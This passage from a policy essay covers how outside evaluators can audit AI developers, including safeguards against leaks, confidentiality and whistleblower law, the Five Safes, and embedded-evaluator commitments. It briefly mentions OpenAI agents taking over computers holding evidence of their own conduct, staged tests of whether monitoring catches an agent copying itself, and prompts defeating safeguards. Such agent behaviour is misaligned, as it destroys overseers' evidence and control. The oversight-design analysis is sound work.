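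The evidence from banks suggests more directly that inspectors' judgment can soften. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim led an internal review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks and had pursued problems less forcefully as a result. But the review also blamed the Fed's culture, in which staff were reluctant to disagree with their superiors, and moving the examiners to another building would not have fixed that.

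Better statistical evidence comes from factories that supply large international brands. Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of these factories in 2016 and found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the same factory before, though some factories may have improved between visits. Auditors also reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, so familiarity is not the only thing that can weaken an audit.

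This evidence is enough to justify rotating inspectors, though it doesn't show how much more lenient they become with each year on site. The NRC has long limited how many years a resident inspector can spend at one plant. The ECB has a separate group of supervisors who follow each bank continuously, and they may join an inspection of that bank but can't lead it. AI companies could divide the work the same way, with resident evaluators familiar with the systems working under a visiting lead who doesn't know the staff.

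AI evaluators may be under more pressure than either group of US inspectors, because an AI company can decide not to invite METR back after a harsh report, while a nuclear plant can't send its inspectors away for writing one.

### Which practices suit an AI company

Physical controls on copying are the easiest to carry over to AI audits. A developer can require evaluators to leave their phones outside and use laptops that the developer configures, monitors and can lock remotely. Charnock and colleagues point to US facilities for highly classified information, where visitors hand over personal devices and anyone without clearance has a constant escort. They argue that such controls can make on-site work safer than remote access, which often requires a developer to expose login credentials over the internet.

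These controls also let the developer watch the audit. A company that manages an evaluator's laptop could read draft findings or see which employee the evaluator plans to question next. The limit in the patent order, which allows monitoring only for copying, would suit AI audits well. Escorts make sense in a data centre, but the ECB's rule is better for interviews because an employee is unlikely to criticise a manager in front of an escort.

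The sealed computer used in patent cases would work poorly for AI audits, because patent experts examine code that stays the same while they read it, whereas an AI developer changes its models, filters and agents' permissions all the time. A fixed copy would show the evaluator how the system used to work. Live access alone isn't enough either, because someone must be able to repeat a test on the same version. The evaluator probably needs both a dated copy for testing and read-only access to the live system, with a log of changes since the copy was made.

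Bank supervisors face a related problem because banks keep revising the models they use to calculate risk. The ECB used to require its approval before any material change, which could lead to an on-site investigation and long periods of running the old and new models side by side. Newer rules let banks introduce a change shortly after applying, with fewer on-site reviews, according to Zawya. An AI developer that had to wait for an inspector before every filter update would either leave known flaws open for longer or stop reporting small changes. It seems more workable to let routine updates proceed and have the evaluator check them afterwards, while holding back major ones such as a new model or wider permissions for internal agents.

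A disconnected computer also has too little power for many AI audits. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident, for example, could not have analysed the transcripts on one. A secured room at an AI developer would therefore have to connect to an isolated part of the developer's computing cluster. The agreement should guarantee a computing budget, because the developer could otherwise limit the audit by rationing computing power.

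Read-only access protects live systems, but it rules out some of the most useful AI tests, such as fine-tuning a model or staging an attack on its monitoring. Nuclear inspectors ask the operator to carry out operations that change something, and bank inspectors can have the bank run its own models. Having an AI company run the tests would again make it possible to fake the results. It would be better for evaluators to run the tests themselves on a separate copy, and for staged attacks on live monitoring to stay within limits agreed beforehand.

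Strict limits on taking copies suit some kinds of evidence better than others. A few printed pages of code may be enough to show that a program uses a patented method. An evaluator may need hundreds of transcripts to show how often agents tried to deceive someone, and readers need a fair sample of them. OpenAI's cap of 30 verbatim extracts resembles the patent order's limit on printouts, but the investigators could not ask a judge for more.

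A secured room cannot stop evaluators from remembering what they learn. Charnock and colleagues note that people working on site may also overhear conversations about matters outside the audit. Seating them away from unrelated teams reduces this risk, but evaluators studying training methods will still learn about those methods. The patent court's model order addresses memory by barring anyone who has seen the code from working on related patent applications until two years after the case ends. This is fairly easy to enforce because patent applications are documented, whereas an evaluator may be able to suggest a better training method to a rival without leaving any record. For AI, preventing evaluators from using what they remember would depend mostly on restrictions on future jobs and legal duties of confidentiality.

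The nuclear practice of refusing individual inspectors needs tighter limits at an AI company. A developer could reasonably object to someone who is about to join a competitor. But there are few qualified AI evaluators, so a developer that could reject any of them might end up choosing its own auditor. The patent court's rule is safer because the objecting side has to give detailed reasons and prove its case if the other side persists.

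In all three industries, inspectors can appeal a refusal to someone with authority over the dispute. OpenAI's investigators had nobody to appeal to when the company at first rejected their proposal for broader datasets. A developer could copy these industries' rules on locks, laptops and visitor logs and still give evaluators no way to appeal a refusal.

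## Contracts and laws that bind and protect evaluators

After evaluators leave a developer's premises, legal duties limit what they do with what they have learned. Evaluators also need legal protection, since a developer may sue them or cut off their access when they report bad news. A strict confidentiality agreement makes leaks less likely, but it can also keep an evaluator from reporting a danger.

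### Confidentiality duties

For most AI evaluators, the duty of secrecy comes from a contract. According to Charnock and colleagues, the usual documents are a non-disclosure agreement, an engagement letter and rules of engagement. The engagement letter sets out the work, and the rules of engagement, which come from cybersecurity testing, set out which tests are allowed. A developer can also require evaluators to delete their notes or leave them with a third party.

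Some commercial agreements include a "residuals clause", which lets the recipient of confidential information use whatever they retain in unaided memory. An evaluator who works for several developers would want this clause, but a developer would be unwise to agree to it.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model presumably have the same duty. It is less clear whether the duty covers an evaluator whom a developer hires to satisfy the Code of Practice. Article 78 also preserves the exception in EU trade-secret law for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

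### Financial auditing after Sarbanes-Oxley

US financial auditors work under a much more complete set of rules. Their duty of secrecy comes mainly from the profession's own code, which forbids them to disclose confidential client information without the client's consent unless the law requires it. Congress added stronger rules on independence in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it.

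| Safeguard | Auditors of US public companies | AI evaluators in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | Independent directors on the board's audit committee | Usually the developer's management |
| Other work for the client | The Act bars bookkeeping, systems design and several other services | Each evaluator sets its own policy |
| Time with one client | Lead partners rotate after five years | No general limit |
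| Taking a top job at the client | The audit firm can lose the client for a year | No general limit |
| Declaring conflicts of interest | In writing, before the work starts and every year | Mostly voluntary |
| Outside inspection | Every year for the largest firms | None |

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which carries out the inspections and can fine audit firms or bar them from auditing public companies. The audited company still pays its auditor, so the Act didn't remove the main conflict of interest, but an auditor who is lenient with a client now risks being penalized by the Board.

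If someone who worked on a company's audit takes one of a few senior posts there, such as chief executive or chief financial officer, the audit firm generally can't audit that company until a year has passed. Similarly, for a year after leaving their jobs, certain senior US bank examiners can't accept paid work from a bank they supervised.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite both rules in arguing that cooling-off periods could stop evaluators from taking secrets to a developer's competitors. The precedents don't fit that purpose well, because they restrict moves to the organisation that the person examined, to keep examiners from softening their findings to please a future employer. Neither rule prevents an auditor or examiner from immediately joining that organisation's competitor, the move an AI developer fears most.

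Developers may not be able to fill this gap by contract, because several of the leading ones are based in California, which voids most agreements that stop a person from working for a competitor. A statute could impose the restriction instead. During a one-year ban, much of what an evaluator knows about training methods would probably go out of date, but the ban would also make it harder to recruit evaluators from an already small pool.

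Financial auditing has had its own leaks. From 2015, KPMG hired staff from the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Some of the information came from an employee still at the board. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over the leaks and over cheating on internal training exams. The board's staff had duties of confidentiality, but some broke them for the sake of a job at KPMG.

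### What a small evaluator could pay

KPMG could afford $50 million, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many organisations that assess AI are relatively small. Suppose an evaluator with $5 million in assets causes a leak that costs a developer $2 billion. The developer might win a judgment for the full amount but would recover at most 0.25% of its loss. Raising the penalty in the contract would not deter the evaluator further, because paying $5 million would already bankrupt it.

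Insurance would help a little. A policy is unlikely to cover billions in losses, but an insurer might refuse to cover an evaluator with poor security, which would give the evaluator a reason to improve it.

If a competitor knowingly uses secrets that an evaluator leaked, the developer can also sue the competitor, which may be richer than the evaluator. In 2018, Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million to settle a lawsuit accusing it of benefiting from self-driving car secrets in files that a former Waymo engineer had taken. In the United States, people who steal trade secrets can also go to prison for up to ten years. But neither threat does much to prevent leaks from an honest evaluator whose laptop is hacked, and no lawsuit will recover model weights once they are on the open internet or a hostile government has them.

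Contracts are a reasonable main safeguard for material such as internal test reports, where a leak would be embarrassing or costly but not disastrous. Model weights and weapon-making instructions need technical or physical protection that still works when the evaluator is careless.

### When a court demands the documents

Even a careful evaluator may have to hand over the information it holds. In July 2019 Capital One, a US bank, discovered that a hacker had taken data on about 106 million people. Its law firm hired Mandiant, a security consultancy, to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. Capital One refused, arguing that the report was "work product", material prepared for litigation, which opponents normally can't see.

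In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for much the same work, and the court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accounting firm. A court would probably be at least as likely to order the release of an AI audit report, since developers don't commission audits mainly to prepare for lawsuits.

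Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite the case to explain why developers may hesitate to give evaluators board minutes, incident reports and unredacted assessments. They also point out that if audits stay voluntary, developers that agree to them take on a legal risk that others avoid.

Sharing an existing record with an evaluator usually seems to add less legal risk than developers may fear. Someone who sues a developer can usually demand its minutes and logs whether or not an evaluator has seen them. The risk is greater for legal advice, because showing it to an outsider can end the privilege that protects it. An audit also creates new evidence. If it shows that a monitoring system misses a fifth of staged attacks, a plaintiff can use that figure.

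Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend notice terms, which require the evaluator to tell the developer about a demand for documents unless the law forbids it. This gives the developer time to ask the court to cancel or narrow the demand. The developer can also seek a protective order like those in patent cases. Such an order can keep the documents from competitors and the press, but the people suing the developer will still read them. The contract should also settle who pays the evaluator's lawyers, because a long dispute could cost a small organisation more than the audit did.

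Financial auditors have somewhat better protection. In 2010 a US appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not given up work-product protection by showing documents to its auditor, Deloitte, partly because Deloitte had a professional duty to keep them confidential. Sarbanes-Oxley also keeps documents that the oversight board receives during inspections out of civil lawsuits. Congress could give AI evaluators similar protection, which would make developers more willing to share. But if that protection also covered the developer's own copies, people harmed by an AI system could lose evidence they need.

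### Safe harbor for people who test models

Many people who find flaws in AI systems test public products without any agreement with the developer, often against the terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading developers' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. They also report, from informal discussions with colleagues, that some researchers chose less sensitive topics as a result or shared their findings only with close contacts.

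They propose two commitments:

- **A legal safe harbor**, in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy.
- **A technical safe harbor**, in which the developer doesn't suspend or restrict researchers' accounts for doing that research.

The technical commitment is harder to design, because someone seeking help with a chemical weapon could also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let trusted universities or non-profits decide which accounts qualify, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. They also argue that developers alone shouldn't judge whether research was in good faith. That seems right, since a company is most tempted to doubt a researcher's motives when the findings are embarrassing.

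A safe harbor binds only the developer that offers it. It can't stop a prosecution or a lawsuit by a third party, such as a company whose data appeared in the model's answers. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a study of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may not count as security research.

Developers have adopted the idea only in part. In 2024 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already offered some protection to people who reported ordinary security flaws, though Anthropic and Meta kept the final say on who had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal. By September 2026, even evaluators whom developers had invited could not count on such protection. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum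 Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, still asked for "reasonable protections against retaliatory litigation", along with narrower non-disclosure agreements and funding that would continue after unflattering findings.

A safe harbor can also discourage leaks if it covers only evaluators who stay within the agreed methods and scope. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend including a safe harbor with these limits in the evaluation agreement.

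Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to run flaw-disclosure programmes modelled on bug bounties, in which companies reward outsiders for reporting software bugs. The programmes would cover a broad range of flaws and include a legal safe harbor. The paper also proposes shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected, because a prompt that defeats one developer's safeguards often works on another's.

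Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, an evaluator who discovers how to get past one company's chemistry filter may not be allowed to warn a second company with the same weakness. An agreement could allow such a warning after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, so that the first company has time to fix its filter.

### Whistleblowing and confidentiality agreements

Suppose an evaluator finds internal transcripts in which a helpful-only model gave usable instructions for a chemical weapon, but the developer has publicly reported that the model lacks this knowledge. The evaluator has signed an agreement not to disclose the transcripts.

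The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects the evaluator from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It is less clear whether the Act also protects them from a claim for breach of contract, and it doesn't cover reports of conduct that was dangerous but legal. California's SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer's public report in this example may well be illegal, but a vaguer report might not be.

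SB 53's own whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an outside evaluator who does similar work appears to have no protection under it. In the EU, by contrast, the whistleblower directive covers contractors and their staff, and the AI Act extends it to people who report breaches of the Act. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the whistleblower protection in Sarbanes-Oxley, a law that governs financial auditing, extends to employees of a public company's private contractors.

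These laws mainly protect individuals from dismissal and lawsuits. They do little for an evaluation organisation that the developer simply doesn't invite back.

Confidentiality terms can silence people even where a court might not enforce them. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from exit agreements that had barred them from criticising the company, but only after the terms became public. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluation agreements expressly preserve whistleblowing rights. They add that developers may want notice before a disclosure, which could delay the disclosure or discourage evaluators from making it. Notice is reasonable when a plaintiff demands documents, but much less so when an evaluator wants to tell a regulator that the developer is hiding something.

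Securities law handles this conflict by requiring some reports. An auditor who finds a probable illegal act must tell the company's management and make sure its audit committee knows. If the act is serious and the board doesn't deal with it, the matter must go to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over that report. Auditors therefore don't have to break their contract to do what they think is right, and clients know the rule before they hire one.

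### AEF-1, a set of minimum terms

AI evaluators have begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. Early adopters include Transluce, METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks. All three are evaluators, so their adoption doesn't commit any developer to the terms.

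Under AEF-1, evaluators must at least be able to send the model open-ended queries and should ideally have access to its internals, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). They also need enough computing power and time, and control over scope, methods and how they present the results. The developer may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

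SecureBio helped write the standard and has described how it applies the standard in its own work. It sometimes lets companies cover the cost of an assessment, but never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable. SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. It keeps some test questions entirely private so that it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on the ones it has shared.

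*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's conflict-of-interest rules are full of loopholes. The checklist covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but has no specific question about recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. The journal PNAS, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which was correct as the question was worded.

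The example is less damning than it sounds, because Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures. But another evaluator could easily disclose only what the checklist asks for. Adding a question about ties in the previous few years and any current job talks would fix this with little effort. Barring everyone with such ties would be harder, because many qualified evaluators have worked for a developer.

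Bak-Coleman also notes that the rule against control applies only to the developer under assessment, not to its competitors. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a competitor with influence over an assessor might want harsher findings or the developer's secrets.

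The standard is also limited to single evaluations. Adan and colleagues point out that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be assessed, and doesn't address whether that access will last.

AEF-1 also has no equivalent of the accounting oversight board, which can fine or ban an audit firm that falsely declares its independence. An evaluator that fills in the AEF-1 checklist misleadingly risks little more than criticism from people such as Bak-Coleman.

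## How research data centres combine safeguards, applied to an AI audit

Contracts deter leaks, locked rooms prevent copying and enclaves limit what a program can reveal, but each leaves gaps that another has to cover. National statistics offices and health bodies have combined such safeguards for more than 20 years in research data centres, where approved researchers analyse confidential records such as business surveys or medical histories.

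### The Five Safes

The UK's Office for National Statistics devised the scheme now called the Five Safes in 2003, to explain its own secure data laboratory. In 2016 Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes*, set out the questions it asks about any request for data:

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- Safe people: will the researchers follow the rules?
- Safe data: could someone identify a person or company from the data itself?
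- Safe settings: does the facility limit unauthorised use?
- Safe outputs: could the results reveal anything confidential?

"Safe" is a matter of degree, and strong answers to some questions can make up for weak answers to others. An office that puts a file on the open internet gives up control over projects, people and settings, so it must first remove nearly all the identifying detail. If trained researchers use the same file in a secure facility, much more detail can stay. Desai and colleagues would adjust the data last, because the other controls take time and money but removing detail limits the research itself. Ritchie and Tava later argued in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?* that the project should come first, since its expected benefit has to justify the loss of privacy.

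Suppose an economist wants to know whether factory closures lower wages in nearby towns. The office first checks that the law allows this use and that the public would benefit. The economist then takes a course on the rules and the reasons for them. Staff remove names and addresses from the wage records but leave pay, industry and town. The economist works from a university desk through a remote connection. The records appear on screen, but the files stay on the office's servers, and software logs each action.

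After some weeks, the economist asks to take out a table of average pay by town and industry. A checker notices that one figure covers three firms, one of which employs almost everyone, so a reader could closely estimate that firm's average pay. The economist merges two industries in the table, and the checker releases it.

Some centres apply fixed rules at this last stage, such as requiring every figure to be based on at least ten firms or people. Such rules take little expertise to apply, but they block harmless results and can let risky ones through. Desai and colleagues prefer to use the rules as a starting point and let a trained checker decide. They cite a finding that the first centre to work this way had running costs about a tenth of those at comparable European centres and served more researchers.

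### Known breaches

Desai and colleagues describe accidental breaches as almost non-existent, but they give no breach rate. They write that most misuse by academics comes from mistakes, and most of the rest from researchers who ignore rules they find inconvenient. Desai and colleagues knew of no statistics office that had pursued a criminal case against a researcher, so threats of prosecution are not very credible. Researchers take the loss of access or funding much more seriously.

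A more recent case went worse. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, based its access rules on the Five Safes. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned it that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) found three listings that appeared to offer records of individual participants, without names or addresses. It believes nobody bought the data.

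The Next Web called the incident a contract violation by trusted researchers. But in two of the three cases, the lead researcher later said the culprit was someone UK Biobank had never approved, using a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank couldn't independently verify these claims.

Since 2024 most researchers had worked on UK Biobank's online platform, which blocked downloads of the original files. They could still download their results, and nobody checked whether a file labelled as results contained participants' records. To keep outputs safe, UK Biobank reviewed publications, which can't catch files that researchers never publish. It had begun planning an automated check, partly because it estimated that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff. About 700 institutions also hadn't confirmed deleting data they had downloaded under older rules.

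UK Biobank therefore had an answer to all five questions, but someone using a borrowed login got past several of those safeguards at once. UK Biobank had vetted and trained the account's owner, not the person using it. Its monitoring for leaked data also missed the listings, and it might not have known about them without the tip-off. Other centres may also have missed breaches, so their low breach counts should be read with some caution.

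### Access by law under the Digital Services Act

A data centre's owner usually decides who can use it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator decides which researchers get access to data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million users in the EU. Researchers who study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to children, can apply under Article 40(4) for data that isn't public (European Commission, 2025). The delegated act that sets out the detailed procedure took effect on 29 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *DSA*, 2025).

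The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, most often Ireland, decides on applications. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk by Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, on what applicants need. They must work at an academic institution, be free of commercial interests, and supply a data management plan, a data protection assessment and security controls that meet an international standard.

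If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" and sets the legal, organisational and technical conditions of access. The platform can object that access would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. The regulator monitors the researchers and can withdraw their access at any time, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

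This would give an AI evaluator someone to appeal to, which the investigators at OpenAI lacked. But the procedure has been very slow. Researchers had filed 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that none had obtained any data by then. In mid-September, Weller said that regulators still hadn't approved any application.

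DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that one team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened and waited about 80 working days for an answer. That is about four times the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most model evaluations. The application failed on five of seven criteria, including security and confidentiality, even though two of the team had taken part in a pilot on how to run the scheme. Applicants also have to guess what data a platform holds, because the catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial.

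So far the scheme shows that a legal right to data can be of little use if the security requirements are hard to meet. There is no evidence yet on whether its safeguards prevent leaks, because none of the applicants had received any data.

The scheme will soon cover an AI developer. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has to comply by January 2027. Vetted researchers can then apply for its non-public data. Search Engine Journal notes that the designation is based on the number of people who use ChatGPT's search. OpenAI may therefore argue that records about training data fall outside the designation.

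### Checking that a developer filtered its training data

Suppose a developer says it filtered a model's training data to remove texts useful for making biological weapons, and an outside evaluator has to check this. The figures below are invented.

The two sides first settle the project question by agreeing which topics, which model and which stages of training the claim covers. The evaluators will need the filter, a list of what it removed, the final training data, and records of which files the training run read, but not the model's weights. Giving people only the access their task requires is known as least privilege, and Charnock and colleagues list it among the controls that other industries use. The safeguard at this step is a written legal agreement on scope that also names someone outside the company to settle disputed requests.

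The developer checks the evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts of interest and trains them in the handling rules. Each evaluator gets an account that expires when the audit ends and requires a fingerprint at every login. The fingerprint check is a technical safeguard that would have made it much harder to lend an account at UK Biobank.

The rejected texts are probably the most dangerous data here, because they bring together the most harmful biology papers the filter found. The evaluators should start with counts by topic and source, and open individual texts only to check whether the filter classified them correctly. Software can mask personal details in the texts they open.

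The setting is a secured room with a search tool that displays one text at a time and can't export anything. The evaluators run three tests there:

1. They put 300 hazardous texts of their own through the filter. If 15 get through, it misses about 5% of texts like these. An enclave could keep the developer from reading the texts and adjusting the filter to them.
2. They search the final training data for hazardous texts that remain. A random sample is too weak for this. If 3,000 random texts include no hazardous ones, the evaluators can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 are hazardous (3 ÷ 3,000). In a collection of a billion texts, that still allows for nearly a million. They need targeted searches as well.
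3. They compare a digital fingerprint of the data they searched with the one recorded when training began. Otherwise the developer could show them a cleaned copy. They do the same for data added later, during fine-tuning.

At the output step, a checker reads the evaluators' report before it leaves the room. The checker can release the miss rate, the number of hazardous texts found, the result of the fingerprint comparison and a list of refused requests, but not the titles of dangerous papers or the filter's exact thresholds. The checker needs some judgement. If the filter missed most texts in one language, a fixed ban on describing the filter's weaknesses would suppress the audit's main finding, but publishing it immediately might help an attacker. The checker could release the overall miss rate at once and the detail after the developer has retrained the model.

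### Which safeguards address which leaks

The table sorts possible safeguards for such an audit by what they do. Many come from Charnock and colleagues' list. The row for weights matters only if the evaluators also test the model.

| What could leak | Technical | Physical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Prevents: accounts can't open the files. Detects: alerts on large transfers | Prevents: no personal devices or drives in the room | Deters: damages and trade-secret law |
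| Training methods and sources | Prevents: only agreed results leave the system | Prevents: documents stay in the room | Deters: confidentiality agreement |
| Know-how in an evaluator's memory | Prevents, in part: evaluators see only what the task requires | Prevents, in part: seats away from unrelated teams | Deters: limits on the evaluator's next job |
| Hazardous texts | Prevents: no bulk export. Detects: logs of unusual searches | Prevents: no cameras or phones. Detects: checks at the door | Deters: loss of access and future work |
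| Details of filters | Prevents: output check | Prevents: notes stay in the room | Deters: agreed date for publication |
| Personal data | Prevents: software hides names. Detects: logs of opened records | Prevents: no printing | Deters: data protection law |

The legal column contains only deterrents, which work poorly against the mistakes Desai and colleagues found most common. Know-how has the weakest protection. The table also has few entries for detection. Logs help only if someone reads them, and Desai and colleagues observe that secure centres rarely monitor even their security cameras.

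### Why shared causes matter more than a fourth layer

A table with something in every cell can be too reassuring, because one event may defeat a whole row of safeguards. Suppose three layers protect the hazardous texts, again with invented figures. The block on exports fails in 10% of attempts to take the texts out, the check at the door in 5%, and the output check in 20%. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001 of attempts, or 0.1%.

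Now add a 2% chance of a single cause that defeats all three, such as a dishonest insider who can change the software, wave someone through the door and approve the output. The total becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the insider. The next table compares some ways of reducing it, where the fourth layer fails 10% of the time by itself.

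| Arrangement | Chance that everything fails |
|---|---|
| Three layers, no shared cause | 0.1% |
| Three layers, 2% shared cause | 2.1% |
| Fourth layer that the insider can also defeat | 2.0% |
| Three layers, shared cause halved to 1% | 1.1% |
| Fourth layer that the insider can't touch | 0.2% |

The number of safeguards matters less than whether a single person, password or piece of software can bypass them all. If an insider can already bypass three safeguards, adding a fourth that they can also bypass achieves almost nothing. Splitting the insider's powers among several people would help more, and using an output checker who works for another organisation would help most.

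Shared causes have already appeared in AI audits. Google controlled both the model and the data centre in its enclave trial, and OpenAI's agents took over computers that held evidence of their own conduct. An urgent release date could also be a shared cause if tired staff skip several checks on the same evening.

Nobody has measured the real failure rates. Desai and colleagues likewise report that the available evidence on data centres doesn't support a numerical estimate of how likely an attack is. The invented figures are useful for comparing designs, but a developer that announced a 0.1% risk from such a calculation would be assuming, without having shown it, that the safeguards fail independently.

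### What too many controls cost

Each control takes time to run. After the Xianyu listings, UK Biobank closed its platform to all researchers on 23 April and planned to reopen it in phases from September. Researchers complained that the closure threatened thesis deadlines and delayed funded projects. According to UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP*, they would at first be unable to download results after the reopening, and the manual checks due later in the year would have limited capacity. Part of the delay arose because UK Biobank had too few controls earlier and had to add an output check in a hurry. A similar pause in an AI audit could last longer than the model stays in use.

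Abandoned lines of inquiry are harder to notice. Suppose the evaluators in the biology audit find that most of the surviving hazardous texts came from one website, and want to see how the developer collected it. If that needs a new approval that takes three weeks of a four-week audit, they will probably drop the question, and their report may not mention it. Desai and colleagues cite an argument that public bodies rarely count the loss to society when they turn down a valid project. A developer has even less reason to count it, because the missing finding might have been unfavourable.

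Strict rules can also make people less careful. Desai and colleagues describe a project that required researchers to destroy every copy of the data at the end, including backups. The researchers had to load the data each morning and remove it each evening to keep it out of the overnight backup, and moving sensitive files twice a day creates new chances for mistakes.

The log that would reveal theft also lets the developer monitor its auditor. It records every search, so a developer that reads it learns which topics the evaluators suspect. The developer could then remove texts on those topics before the next audit and leave others in place. A developer that runs the output check sees the findings early and can delay them. An outside custodian could keep the log and tell the developer only about signs of copying.

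Before adding a control, the two sides should ask which leak it would stop that the existing controls wouldn't. If the search tool can't export anything and phones stay outside, an escort behind the evaluators' chairs adds little protection and sees everything they read. An outside output checker takes time, but would still be in place if an insider had defeated the other controls.

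## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators nearly the same access as their own employees. Until then, embedded assessments had been rare and short. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March, and an assessment at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack lasted six days. By early December, OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations, but the terms were much narrower than its chief executive had promised.

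### The September commitments

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the first promise to host outside evaluators on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that calls for slowing the improvement of AI models so that work on their risks can keep up. He said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host them, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights his reason: Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

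Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed the same day. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support for the idea, and the AI Evaluator Forum also counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among its backers. These statements left open how much evaluators would see, since employees' access varies widely, from an intern's to a head of security's.

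On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a broader document at the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", usually called the White House Accord (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes some of its four voluntary steps. Each company will put in place "robust internal controls", work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors. The text adds that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and spoke of naming about ten people to oversee it.

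The Accord covers more companies than the September promises but seems to require less of each. The auditor step, as quoted, doesn't specify how much access auditors should get. An auditor could form some view of a company's controls from documents and a few interviews, so a company could comply with the Accord without giving anything close to employee-like access.

### What employee-like access would involve

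On 21 September, Charnock, Williams and colleagues published a detailed design for embedded assessments, in which evaluators would draw on a developer's systems, staff and documents. To find out whether the company would notice an AI agent starting copies of itself, the evaluators could stage an attempt to test the live monitoring system, ask on-call staff how they handle alerts at night, and read incident reports to see what happened last time. If staff describe a procedure that doesn't appear in any incident report, the evaluators could then investigate why.

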